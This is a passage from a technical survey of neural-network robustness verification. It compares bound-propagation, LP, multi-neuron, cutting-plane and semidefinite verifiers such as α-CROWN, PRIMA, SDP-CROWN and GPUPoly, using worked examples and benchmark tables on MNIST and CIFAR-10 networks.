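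In the three-neuron example from the second section, the goal was to bound y₁ + y₂ − y₃ from below. If both unstable neurons have slope α, the bound is the smaller of −1.8α and 2.2α − 2, one value for each end of x₁'s range. CROWN's rule sets α = 1 and gives −1.8. Lowering α raises the bound until α = ½, where both expressions equal −0.9, the same bound the LP gives. With the same limits l and u, the best slopes always give the LP's bound, because they correspond to the best multipliers in its dual.

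α-CROWN can even beat an LP if the LP's limits are fixed. In the two-layer example from the third section, LP-LAST took the limits −1 and 3 for the sum s = y₁ + y₂ from zonotope bounds and proved w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0.5. α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes behind those limits. Lowering them from ½ to 0 raises the lower limit of s from −1 to 0, which makes w₂ stable and gives a final bound of 0. This is exact, and it requires no LP solver. An LP with the improved limits would also give 0, so the advantage comes entirely from the limits. The convex relaxation barrier still applies, and α-CROWN can never prove more than LP-ALL.

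In practice, α-CROWN can prove less than the layer-wise linear program (LP-ALL). Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on three networks with ℓ2 perturbations in *SDP-CROWN*. On one CIFAR-10 network, both certified 24.5% of the images, but LP-ALL took 0.3 hours per image and α-CROWN took 5.8 seconds. On two MNIST networks, LP-ALL certified 9% and 10% of the images, while α-CROWN certified 1.5% and 0%, probably because gradient ascent stopped short of the best slopes.

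Xu and colleagues developed the method for branch and bound, which requires computing many bounds. On a single GPU, their search ran about 30 times faster than a basic branch and bound search that solves LPs, and up to 3 times faster than the best complete verifiers of the time.

### All the inputs of one ReLU

To prove more than LP-ALL, a verifier needs a tighter relaxation than the triangle. The triangle bounds y₁ using only the sum z₁ = x₁ + x₂. At the input (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0), it allows y₁ = 1.5, because the point (z₁, y₁) = (1, 1.5) lies on the line between (−2, 0) and (2, 2), which are both on the ReLU's graph. But z₁ = −2 requires both inputs to be −1, and no average that includes this corner of the input box has x₁ = 1. The only way to write (1, 0) as an average of corners is half (1, 1) and half (1, −1). Since y₁ is 2 and 0 at these corners, a relaxation that uses both inputs separately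 can limit y₁ to 1.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* derives every inequality of this kind for a ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. Suppose that all the weights wᵢ are positive and that input xᵢ ranges from Lᵢ to Uᵢ. Choose a set I of inputs, and let ℓ(I) be the value that enters the ReLU when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and the rest are at their upper limits. If ℓ(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative once another input h also moves to its lower limit, then

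y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. For a negative weight, the two limits swap roles. In the example, this gives

y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1, y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1, y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding the second and fourth inequalities gives the exact bound y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. The triangle's upper edge for y₁ is only the average of the first two inequalities.

A ReLU with 100 inputs can have up to about 5 × 10³⁰ such inequalities, too many to list, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs. The paper uses this to build two verifiers. OptC2V solves the triangle LP, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solves again. The experiments use three rounds. FastC2V back-substitutes with one of the new inequalities in place of the triangle's upper edge, so it needs no LP solver.

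Poorly chosen inequalities can give a looser bound than the triangle relaxation. In the example, adding y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 gives 2x₁ + 2, and so a bound of 4, while the triangle relaxation gives 3. FastC2V therefore runs ordinary bound propagation first, finds the inequalities violated at the resulting worst-case point, and keeps the best bound it has computed.

The experiments used seven networks and the first 1,000 test images for each. The LP baseline solved LPs to compute every neuron's limits, as LP-ALL does. FastC2V certified more images than this baseline on six of the seven networks and was 2.5 to 49 times faster on those six. For example, on a normally trained MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, FastC2V certified 392 images at 57 seconds each, while the LP certified 307 at 47 minutes each. The LP certified more images only on ConvBig, an MNIST network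 trained for certification, with 743 to FastC2V's 691.

OptC2V certified more images than DeepPoly, FastC2V and the LP on every network. It certified 25 to 257 more images than the LP and took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long. These results are direct evidence that the barrier kept the LP from certifying many provable images. All four methods ran on the same machine, so hardware differences can't explain the gains.

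The LP solver is still the slow part of OptC2V. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) avoids using an LP solver by working with the dual of a closely related relaxation by Ross Anderson and colleagues. That relaxation describes the same region with one extra variable per neuron, which measures how far the ReLU is switched on. In the dual, each inequality has a multiplier, and an inequality with a multiplier of zero has no effect. An active-set solver can therefore store multipliers for a few inequalities, improve them with gradient steps, and add another inequality when the current point violates it. Each step produces a valid bound, so this method can also stop early.

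### Several ReLUs at once

The new inequalities still treat each ReLU separately and allow its inputs to take any combination of values in a box. Deeper in a network, these inputs are outputs of related neurons, so many of the combinations are impossible. A multi-neuron relaxation can rule out some of them.

In the two-neuron example, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, so (z₁, z₂) stays inside the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. The separate bounds on z₁ and z₂ allow a whole square. Cutting the diamond along z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 gives four pieces, and both ReLUs are linear on each. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals z₁ + z₂ on one piece, z₁ or z₂ on two others, and 0 on the last. It is at most 2 on all four, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 also holds on their convex hull. Adding this constraint lowers the LP's bound from 3 to 2.

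Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 as k-ReLU, with a verifier called kPoly. It computes the joint convex hull for small groups of k ReLUs, but an exact hull has 2k dimensions and quickly becomes slow to compute, taking several minutes for a single group of four. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) cut the time to less than 50 milliseconds. It splits the input region in the same way but adds the outputs one at a time and merges the pieces after each addition, so most of the computation is in fewer dimensions. It also approximates the hull instead of computing it exactly. This makes the verifier fast enough to use many overlapping groups, and Müller and colleagues found that many groups of three worked better than fewer large ones.

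PRIMA was tested on several of the networks that *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* had used, with the same radii and images. On the four normally trained, fully connected MNIST networks, it certified 44 to 96 more images than the better of kPoly and OptC2V, taking 159 to 395 seconds per image. On ConvBig, it certified 775 images, only four more than OptC2V, but an attack had already shown that at most 804 were robust.

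PRIMA uses more than multi-neuron constraints. On fully connected networks, it also uses LPs to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons and mixed-integer programs for those in the second layer. On convolutional networks, it encodes some of the last neurons exactly. Because the comparison is between whole verifiers, part of PRIMA's lead over OptC2V may come from these additions rather than from the multi-neuron constraints.

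β-CROWN is a tougher rival. It combines optimised slopes with branch and bound on a GPU, and Müller and colleagues treat it as competitive with PRIMA:

| Network | PRIMA certifies | β-CROWN certifies | Upper bound from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 775 in 11 s | 773 in 144 s | 804 of 1,000 |
| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 446 in 13 s | 462 in 26 s | 482 of 1,000 |
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 483 in 176 s | 493 in 164 s | 613 of 1,000 |
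| ResNet, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 249 in 64 s | 249 in 31 s | 290 of 1,000 |
| CNN-A-Mix, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 57 in 88 s | 43 in 220 s | 69 of 100 |
| CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 43 in 259 s | 46 in 234 s | 83 of 100 |

Neither method does better in every case. PRIMA solves its LPs on a CPU, which Müller and colleagues call its main bottleneck, so differences in runtime reflect the solvers as well as the relaxations.

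The ResNet, with 107,496 neurons, was the only residual network in the comparison, meaning that some of its connections skip layers. kPoly certified 245 images on it, nearly as many as the other two verifiers. Müller and colleagues say this network is so heavily regularised that even complete verification is feasible. The result therefore shows that multi-neuron verifiers can run on residual networks, but not that they gain much there. The upper bound of 290 is the number of correctly classified images, so it doesn't show how many of the other 41 are robust.

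Multi-neuron constraints also work for smooth activation functions. On eight MNIST networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, PRIMA certified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. PRIMA took 28 to 336 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took a second or less.

A more recent approach is to add joint constraints only where they seem most useful. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select two or three neurons in one layer with a score adapted from branch-and-bound heuristics. They use the resulting constraints once, before the complete verifier Marabou begins its search. They posed 344 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes each:

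| Initial bounds | Questions solved | Mean time on solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints on a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The extra constraints helped most on a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved questions rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. But on a network with ReLU, multiplication and softmax layers, the full version, which constrains nearly all neurons, solved all 36 questions, while the selective version solved only 29. The full version was Shmuel and Katz's own implementation, not PRIMA, so we can't infer from its slowness how PRIMA would have done. Each method's mean time also excludes the questions it failed to solve, so the means cover different sets of questions.

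### Cutting planes

The constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 is a cutting plane, or cut, which is an inequality that the real network always satisfies but the relaxed solution violates. OptC2V takes its cuts from a known family. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two extensions of β-CROWN, accept general cuts and use mixed-integer solvers to find them.

Bound propagation can use a cut without an LP solver. For any multiplier μ between 0 and 1, the cut in the example gives

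y₁ + y₂ ≤ (1 − μ)(y₁ + y₂) + 2μ.

Bounding the remaining y₁ + y₂ by 3, as before, gives 3 − μ. Gradient ascent can raise μ to 1, which makes the bound exact. Finding useful cuts is the computationally demanding part.

Chiu and colleagues ran both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS in their 2025 comparison, on nine networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. On the smallest MNIST network, GCP-CROWN certified 41% of the images, BICCOS 38% and β-CROWN 36%. On the six CIFAR-10 networks, neither program beat β-CROWN by more than one percentage point. These results are weak evidence against cuts in general, because the test used ℓ2 perturbations and the tools' designers had mainly worked on per-pixel changes. Chiu and colleagues had to add the ℓ2 constraint to the mixed-integer program themselves.

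### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation can relate neurons to one another without splitting their input region into pieces. Its condition y² = yz is the same as (y − z/2)² = z²/4. Adding this up for both neurons in the example gives

(y₁ − z₁/2)² + (y₂ − z₂/2)² = (z₁² + z₂²)/4 = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ 1.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 can themselves add up to at most √2. This means that

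y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + √2 = x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.41.

The relaxation replaces products such as y₁² with new variables, but the argument still holds because the eigenvalue condition keeps the variable for a square at least as large as the square itself. The relaxation reduces the LP's error from 1 to 0.41.

The semidefinite relaxation requires working with a very large matrix. General solvers take time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Two faster approaches try to avoid this. The first-order solver of Dathathri and colleagues replaces the eigenvalue condition with a penalty on negative eigenvalues, which it estimates by multiplying vectors by the matrix without ever storing it. Müller and colleagues still put its running time at many hours per image and left it out of their comparison because β-CROWN had already done better. Chiu and Zhang's verifier, which appears in later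 tables as BM-Full, writes the large matrix as a product of thin ones.

On the small MNIST network in the 2025 comparison, BM-Full certified 53% of the images in about 0.3 hours each. LP-ALL certified 9% in 75 seconds each. BM-Full was too slow to run on any of the other eight networks.

### Semidefinite bounds without a semidefinite solver

SDP-CROWN uses the semidefinite relaxation only to improve the constant term in the linear bounds that α-CROWN propagates. It is designed for ℓ2 perturbations, where the input lies in a ball. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box before choosing its linear bounds, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

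Suppose the inputs z to a layer of ReLUs lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero, and the task is to bound a weighted sum c·ReLU(z) from below. Chiu and colleagues prove that every vector of slopes g gives the valid bound

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂,

where the minimum applies to each coordinate separately. For a given g, no larger constant term would be valid. Ordinary bound propagation adds up the absolute values of the same coordinates instead of taking their Euclidean length, which can make the constant up to √n times as large. If the ball has another centre, the formula needs one extra parameter per layer, which the program optimises along with the slopes.

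If the two-neuron network takes its inputs from the ball x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 instead of the box, the true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is still 2. Now (z₁, z₂) lies in a ball of radius √2, so each coordinate ranges from −√2 to √2. The usual upper edges give y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + √2, which is at most about 2.41. With c = (−1, −1) and g = (−½, −½), the new formula gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, which is at most 2 and so matches the true maximum.

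On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images at 73 seconds per image, while BICCOS certified 6% at 282 seconds per image. But a crude bound that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5% with almost no computation. Li and colleagues rank Lipschitz bounds as the loosest class, so their success here shows how unusual the test networks are. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all of these networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which also suits SDP-CROWN.

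SDP-CROWN has trouble with ordinary networks because a layer's weights usually stretch a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. It encloses that ellipsoid in an axis-aligned one, which can be far too large. For example, if two neurons have inputs x₁ and x₁ + 0.1x₂, and (x₁, x₂) lies in the unit ball, the inputs never differ by more than 0.1, but SDP-CROWN's ellipsoid allows them to differ by about 2.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape. This brings back a large eigenvalue condition, which the paper replaces with a stricter one that is easier to check. The stricter condition uses the fact that a symmetric matrix's largest eigenvalue never exceeds its largest row sum of absolute values. For the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), the row sums give a limit of 5, while the largest eigenvalue is 4.30. Rescaling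 the coordinates can tighten this limit, here to 4.30, and the program optimises the scaling too. It also optimises the slopes freely, whereas SDP-CROWN restricts them to those α-CROWN could use.

The improvement is largest on networks without Lipschitz regularisation, including versions of CNN-SMALL from the study by Salman and colleagues. The cells give certified accuracy and mean time:

| Network | ℓ2 radius | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | With branch and bound | Upper bound from PGD |
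|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-SMALL, MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 29.5%, 109 s | 42%, 8 s | 69%, 10 s | 86.5%, 27 s | 98% |
| CNN-SMALL, MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 2.5%, 147 s | 33%, 8 s | 90.5%, 4 s | 96.5%, 7 s | 98.5% |
| CNN-SMALL, CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 24%, 105 s | 34.5%, 7 s | 51.5%, 21 s | 61.5%, 40 s | 75.5% |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 12.5%, 122 s | 9%, 8 s | 39.5%, 25 s | 49%, 49 s | 63.5% |
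| CNN-A-Adv4, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 12.5%, 118 s | 14.5%, 7 s | 37.5%, 21 s | 42%, 43 s | 53% |

The affine-image version, even without branch and bound, certifies more than β-CROWN on all five networks and takes at most a fifth as long. The crude Lipschitz bound certifies nothing on any of them, so this result doesn't depend on using networks that are well suited to Lipschitz methods.

Li and colleagues concluded that semidefinite methods take too long. This is still true of methods that solve the full relaxation, which Chiu and colleagues say are limited in practice to about 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and hardware. It is no longer true of methods that derive bounds from a semidefinite relaxation and then propagate them, at least under ℓ2 perturbations. But Li and colleagues' benchmark tested per-pixel changes, and the new results don't carry over to those. The inputs allowed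 under per-pixel changes already form a box, so SDP-CROWN loses its main advantage. The affine-image method has an extension to other norms, but its main experiments use only ℓ2.

### Precision against runtime

The table below lists representative results. Each row has a letter marking its source paper, and times can be compared fairly only between rows with the same letter and the same network.

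- A is *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, which ran everything on one CPU machine.
- B is the PRIMA paper, which used a CPU machine for the fully connected network and one with a GPU for the convolutional network.
- K marks kPoly figures that the PRIMA paper probably copied from kPoly's own publication, since the certified counts are identical and the times fall in the same range.
- C is the 2025 SDP-CROWN paper, which used one machine with a V100 GPU.
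- D is the 2026 affine-image paper.

The 5×100 network has five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, was trained normally, and is tested at ε = 0.026. At most 84.2% of its images are robust, because an attack succeeds on the rest. The corresponding upper bound is 48.2% for ConvSmall, which was trained with PGD and is tested at 2/255, and 54% for the MLP, which was trained with Lipschitz regularisation and is tested at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. CNN-SMALL is the adversarially trained MNIST version from the previous table.

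| Paper | Network | Verifier | Certified | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5×100, MNIST | DeepPoly | 16.0% | 0.7 s |
| A | 5×100, MNIST | FastC2V | 27.9% | 8.7 s |
| A | 5×100, MNIST | LP for every neuron | 20.1% | 50.5 s |
| A | 5×100, MNIST | OptC2V | 42.9% | 136.7 s |
| K | 5×100, MNIST | kPoly | 44.1% | 307 s |
| B | 5×100, MNIST | PRIMA | 51.0% | 159 s |
| A | ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | DeepPoly | 35.9% | 2.8 s |
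| A | ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | FastC2V | 39.0% | 15.3 s |
| A | ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | LP for every neuron | 37.3% | 38.1 s |
| A | ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | OptC2V | 39.8% | 104.8 s |
| K | ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | kPoly | 39.9% | 86 s |
| B | ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | PRIMA | 44.6% | 13 s |
| B | ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | β-CROWN | 46.2% | 26 s |
| C | MLP, MNIST, ℓ2 | α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 s |
| C | MLP, MNIST, ℓ2 | SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 s |
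| C | MLP, MNIST, ℓ2 | LP-ALL | 9% | 75 s |
| C | MLP, MNIST, ℓ2 | GCP-CROWN | 41% | 173 s |
| C | MLP, MNIST, ℓ2 | BICCOS | 38% | 198 s |
| C | MLP, MNIST, ℓ2 | β-CROWN | 36% | 302 s |
| C | MLP, MNIST, ℓ2 | BM-Full | 53% | about 0.3 h |
| D | CNN-SMALL, MNIST, ℓ2 | α-CROWN | 0% | 2.5 s |
| D | CNN-SMALL, MNIST, ℓ2 | SDP-CROWN | 33% | 7.8 s |
| D | CNN-SMALL, MNIST, ℓ2 | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | 90.5% | 4.4 s |
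| D | CNN-SMALL, MNIST, ℓ2 | The same with branch and bound | 96.5% | 7.0 s |
| D | CNN-SMALL, MNIST, ℓ2 | BICCOS | 3.5% | 147 s |

The certified percentages in rows A, K and B are comparable because these papers used the same networks, radii and images. PRIMA therefore proves more than OptC2V on the 5×100 network (51.0% against 42.9%). Their times, 159 and 136.7 seconds respectively, don't show which is faster. Neither percentages nor times are comparable between the per-pixel tests and the ℓ2 tests.

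On all three networks where the layer-wise LP appears, another verifier certifies more in less time. FastC2V does so on the first two, and on the MLP, SDP-CROWN certifies more than three times as much in a thirtieth of the time. The LP is still useful on some networks. On ConvBig for MNIST, for instance, it certifies more than FastC2V and takes a quarter of OptC2V's time.

BM-Full's 53% certified accuracy in the table is doubtful. The 2026 paper tests the same MLP at the same radius and reports the same figures as the 2025 paper for α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and the crude Lipschitz bound, but its attack leaves only 50.5% of the images robust. If both papers used the same 200 images, BM-Full must have certified at least five that have adversarial examples. A slight difference in the network or the test set would also explain the conflict, but until someone checks, BM-Full's near-perfect score is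 not reliable evidence of how tight the full semidefinite relaxation is.

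## Do the rankings hold on convolutional, residual and larger networks?

The largest network in the last section's comparison of multi-neuron verifiers had 107,496 neurons. Many image classifiers have millions, and at that size the only practical methods are intervals, zonotopes, linear bound propagation and mixtures of the three. The ranking of these fast methods comes mostly from small networks. It may not hold on larger ones, because the bounds can become loose or a program can run out of time or memory.

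### What changes with the architecture

As networks get deeper or wider, the computation needed for linear bound propagation grows much faster than that for interval bounds. To bound the neurons in one layer, linear bound propagation substitutes their formulas back through every earlier layer, and each step multiplies two matrices of coefficients. With N neurons per layer, each multiplication takes about N³ operations, and a network with n layers needs roughly n²/2 of them. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, therefore give the number of operations for DeepPoly as order n²N³, which grows fourfold when the depth doubles and eightfold when the width doubles. Interval bounds still take only about as much computation as two runs of the network.

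Memory is often the tighter limit. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 neurons, so a full matrix of coefficients between two such layers has 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 GB in single precision. Most of these entries are zero, because with 3 × 3 filters each neuron depends on only 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 neurons in the previous layer. Storing only the nonzero entries takes about 150 MB.

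This saving shrinks with each layer of back-substitution. If a neuron depends on a window w neurons wide, the next substitution widens it to (w − 1)s + f, where f is the filter's width and s its stride. With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1, the widths are 3, 5, 7 and so on. Ten layers back, the window is 21 neurons wide and covers more than 40% of the grid.

A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so a program can store them once. ReLUs remove this saving too, because each ReLU has its own slope, and after substitution through a ReLU layer the coefficients differ from one position to the next. On a 32 × 32 grid, that multiplies the number of stored values by 1,024. General-purpose matrix libraries can't exploit the remaining structure, and Müller, Serre and colleagues found that programs built on these libraries ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons.

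To bound a network with skip connections tightly, a verifier must also account for branches that depend on the same input. In a residual block, one branch computes a function of the input, and the result is added to the output of another branch, which often carries the input unchanged. For example, if a block outputs x − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 2, the true output lies between −1 and 0. Interval bounds treat the two branches as unrelated and give −3 to 2. A verifier gets a much tighter range by substituting back along both branches and adding the coefficients of x where they meet. The range is then −1 to 2/3 with the zonotope's lines and exactly −1 to 0 with CROWN's.

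Interval bounds also get looser from layer to layer, even without ReLUs. Suppose every layer replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Two such layers double both inputs, so ten layers multiply them by 32. Interval bounds double in width at every layer, so after ten layers they are 1,024 times as wide as the input range. Back-substitution is exact here because the layers are affine, but it also accumulates error when there are ReLUs between them.

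### How far back does a verifier need to substitute?

A verifier can save time by substituting back through only a few layers and then inserting the limits it already has. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 networks in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*. Their compiler, Neuton, turns a short description of a verifier into a program, so the variants they compared share most of their code. This removes much of the uncertainty about implementation that affects Li and colleagues' benchmark.

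| Dataset and training | Networks | ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 8 fully connected, 2 convolutional | 0.004 |
| MNIST, PGD | 2 fully connected, 1 convolutional | 0.005 |
| MNIST, DiffAI | 1 fully connected | 0.004 |
| MNIST, DiffAI | 3 convolutional, 1 residual | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 5 fully connected, 2 convolutional | 0.00004 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 2 fully connected, 3 convolutional | 0.0005 |
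| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 2 convolutional | 0.002 and 0.004 |

DiffAI is a training method that, like CROWN-IBP, minimises a loss based on certified bounds.

The study varied the number of layers, p, through which DeepPoly substitutes. At p = 0 this is essentially interval arithmetic, and at full depth it is ordinary DeepPoly. The running time rose with p, but the share of certified images stopped rising at values of p that ranged from 0 to the full depth, depending on the network. On networks where it stopped rising early, ending the substitution at that p made verification up to 139 times faster without reducing the number of images certified.

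Singh, Sarita and colleagues conclude in their appendix that the training method cannot predict the depth at which precision levels off. For six representative networks, they report that more substitution generally keeps helping after normal training, while the gain levels off after PGD training, but the results for all 32 networks don't support this pattern. Anyone who wants the saving therefore has to find the depth by trial, for instance on a small sample of images, and that search reduces the benefit if there are only a few images to verify.

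The experiment also can't separate the effect of training from the effect of radius. The normally trained CIFAR-10 networks are tested at a radius of 0.00004, about a hundredth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, while the PGD-trained ones are tested at a radius more than ten times larger. Li and colleagues' smallest CIFAR-10 radius, 0.5/255, is about 50 times larger than 0.00004. Few neurons are unstable at very small radii, so the depths found here may not carry over to 8/255. The study includes only one residual network, so it provides little evidence about skip connections.

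Neuton also made it easy to mix the fast methods. Over the 32 networks, interval bounds had a mean precision of 23% and DeepPoly 74%. A hybrid called ZID, which uses DeepZ in the early layers, intervals in the middle and DeepPoly at the end, reached 51%. It was faster than DeepPoly on every network, but it certified more than plain intervals on only 22 of the 32.

Another hybrid, PolyZono, tests the ranking of zonotopes and linear bounds more directly because it keeps both for every neuron. The second section's small examples showed that a zonotope can give a tighter bound than CROWN, so PolyZono could have certified images that DeepPoly missed. But it matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and took longer on every one. The tests used batches of 10 or 100 images, which would hide a very small gain, but the zonotope must rarely change the result on networks like these.

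Zonotopes are supposed to make up for their looseness with speed, and in Neuton the zonotope-based DeepZ was faster than DeepPoly on 27 of the 32 networks. The five exceptions are all convolutional. The largest gap among these was on ConvSuper, a DiffAI-trained MNIST network, where DeepZ took 115 seconds for a batch of ten images and DeepPoly took 71.

### Residual networks and cheap intermediate bounds

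Most of the computation in linear bound propagation goes into bounding the hidden neurons. CROWN-IBP avoids this by using interval bounds for those neurons. Müller, Serre and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with full DeepPoly on 16 networks, including six residual ones. Their program, GPUPoly, runs DeepPoly on a GPU. It stores only the coefficients within each neuron's receptive field, and it processes the two branches of a residual block separately before adding their coefficients.

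The table groups the results by training method. The percentages are shares of all test images, 10,000 for the fully connected and convolutional networks and 1,000 for the residual ones.

| Training | Network | Neurons | ε | Correct | CROWN-IBP certifies | DeepPoly certifies | Median time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6×500, MNIST | 3,010 | 8/255 | 98.4% | 0% | 72.9% | 9 ms |
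| Normal | ConvSuper, MNIST | 88,000 | 8/255 | 99.0% | 0% | 88.9% | 266 ms |
| Normal | 6×500, CIFAR-10 | 3,010 | 1/500 | 56.1% | 0% | 45.2% | 8 ms |
| PGD | ResNetTiny, CIFAR-10 | 311,000 | 1/500 | 76.8% | 0% | 65.1% | 11.7 s |
| PGD | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 558,000 | 1/500 | 82.3% | 0% | 64.8% | 397 s |
| DiffAI | ConvBig, MNIST | 48,000 | 0.3 | 97.0% | 53.1% | 88.1% | 0.5 ms |
| DiffAI | ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 62,000 | 8/255 | 46.0% | 16.5% | 26.5% | 0.7 ms |
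| DiffAI | ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 230,000 | 8/255 | 46.2% | 16.7% | 28.4% | 4.5 ms |
| DiffAI | ResNetTiny, CIFAR-10 | 311,000 | 8/255 | 37.1% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 4 ms |
| DiffAI | SkipNet18, CIFAR-10 | 558,000 | 8/255 | 32.1% | 11.4% | 26.0% | 17 ms |
| DiffAI | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 558,000 | 8/255 | 37.2% | 13.8% | 26.8% | 17 ms |
| DiffAI | ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 967,000 | 8/255 | 35.6% | 12.6% | 22.9% | 35 ms |
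| CROWN-IBP | IBP_large_0.2, MNIST | 176,000 | 0.258 | 99.0% | 40.7% | 71.2% | 9 ms |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP_large_0.4, MNIST | 176,000 | 0.3 | 98.2% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 3 ms |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP_large_2_255, CIFAR-10 | 230,000 | 2/255 | 70.8% | 54.5% | 55.9% | 12 ms |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP_large_8_255, CIFAR-10 | 230,000 | 8/255 | 45.4% | 32.9% | 33.0% | 4 ms |

DeepPoly certifies more than CROWN-IBP on all 16 networks, and the gap depends mainly on how the network was trained. After normal or PGD training, CROWN-IBP certifies nothing, even on the network with only 3,010 neurons. After CROWN-IBP training, the two methods are within 1.4 percentage points of each other on three of the four networks. On the fourth, IBP_large_0.2, CROWN-IBP trails by 30 points. If the 0.2 in the network's name is its training radius, it was tested at a larger radius (0.258) than it was trained for.

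The residual networks in the DiffAI group at radius 8/255 share the same training but differ in depth. CROWN-IBP certifies 83% as many images as DeepPoly on the 12-layer ResNetTiny, but only 51% as many on ResNet18 and 55% as many on ResNet34. CROWN-IBP, which needs less computation, therefore falls further behind DeepPoly on the two deeper networks, though the gap does not grow steadily with depth.

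The results after CROWN-IBP training seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' benchmark, where full CROWN did far worse than CROWN-IBP on such networks. CROWN and DeepPoly use the same relaxation, so the difference probably lies in how the programs use it. GPUPoly starts with an interval pass, then computes a bound from the current limits after every substitution step and keeps the best one so far. A verifier that follows this rule and also clips each ReLU's lower limit at zero can never be looser than interval arithmetic, but one that uses only the bound at the input layer can be.

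This comparison doesn't include plain interval bounds. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, interval bounds beat the CROWN-IBP verifier on most networks trained with CROWN-IBP, so GPUPoly's lead over them could be even smaller than its lead over CROWN-IBP.

Training affects the running time even more than it affects the certificates. GPUPoly needs a median of 397 seconds per image on the PGD-trained ResNet18 and 17 milliseconds on the DiffAI-trained version, although the second test uses a radius about 16 times larger. The times differ because GPUPoly stops substituting for a neuron once its limits show that it is stable, since tighter limits would then gain nothing. Certified training leaves few unstable neurons, and the interval pass alone is enough to show that most neurons are stable. Stopping early for individual neurons saves time without changing the result, whereas a fixed substitution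 depth has to suit the whole network. On the networks with certified training, however, a small share of images took orders of magnitude longer than the median.

Early stopping also explains much of the speed-up over the older CPU version of DeepPoly, which gives the same certificates. The ratio of the paper's median times is roughly 900 to 1,900 on three normally trained networks and 22,000 to 68,000 on three DiffAI-trained ones. Switching to a graphics processor would not by itself produce such a large difference between the two groups.

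Without a GPU implementation, DeepPoly was hardly usable on residual networks. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the CPU program took around 41 hours to verify one image on the DiffAI-trained ResNet18 at 8/255. The paper proposes summarising each block of layers so that the verifier doesn't have to substitute through all of them again. This loses precision, and anyone with a suitable graphics card had much less reason to accept that loss once GPUPoly existed.

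The running times for CROWN-IBP on the residual networks, 5 to 60 seconds, can't be used to compare the method's speed with that of others. The original program didn't support residual networks, so Müller, Serre and colleagues wrote a version without many of its optimisations. That version was slower than full DeepPoly on the DiffAI-trained networks.

### Networks with millions of neurons

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scaling results. Its framework, Scepter, builds on Neuton. The pattern of zero and repeated coefficients depends mostly on a network's architecture, so Scepter computes it once and generates a program for that architecture that works with any weights and input. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the bounds.

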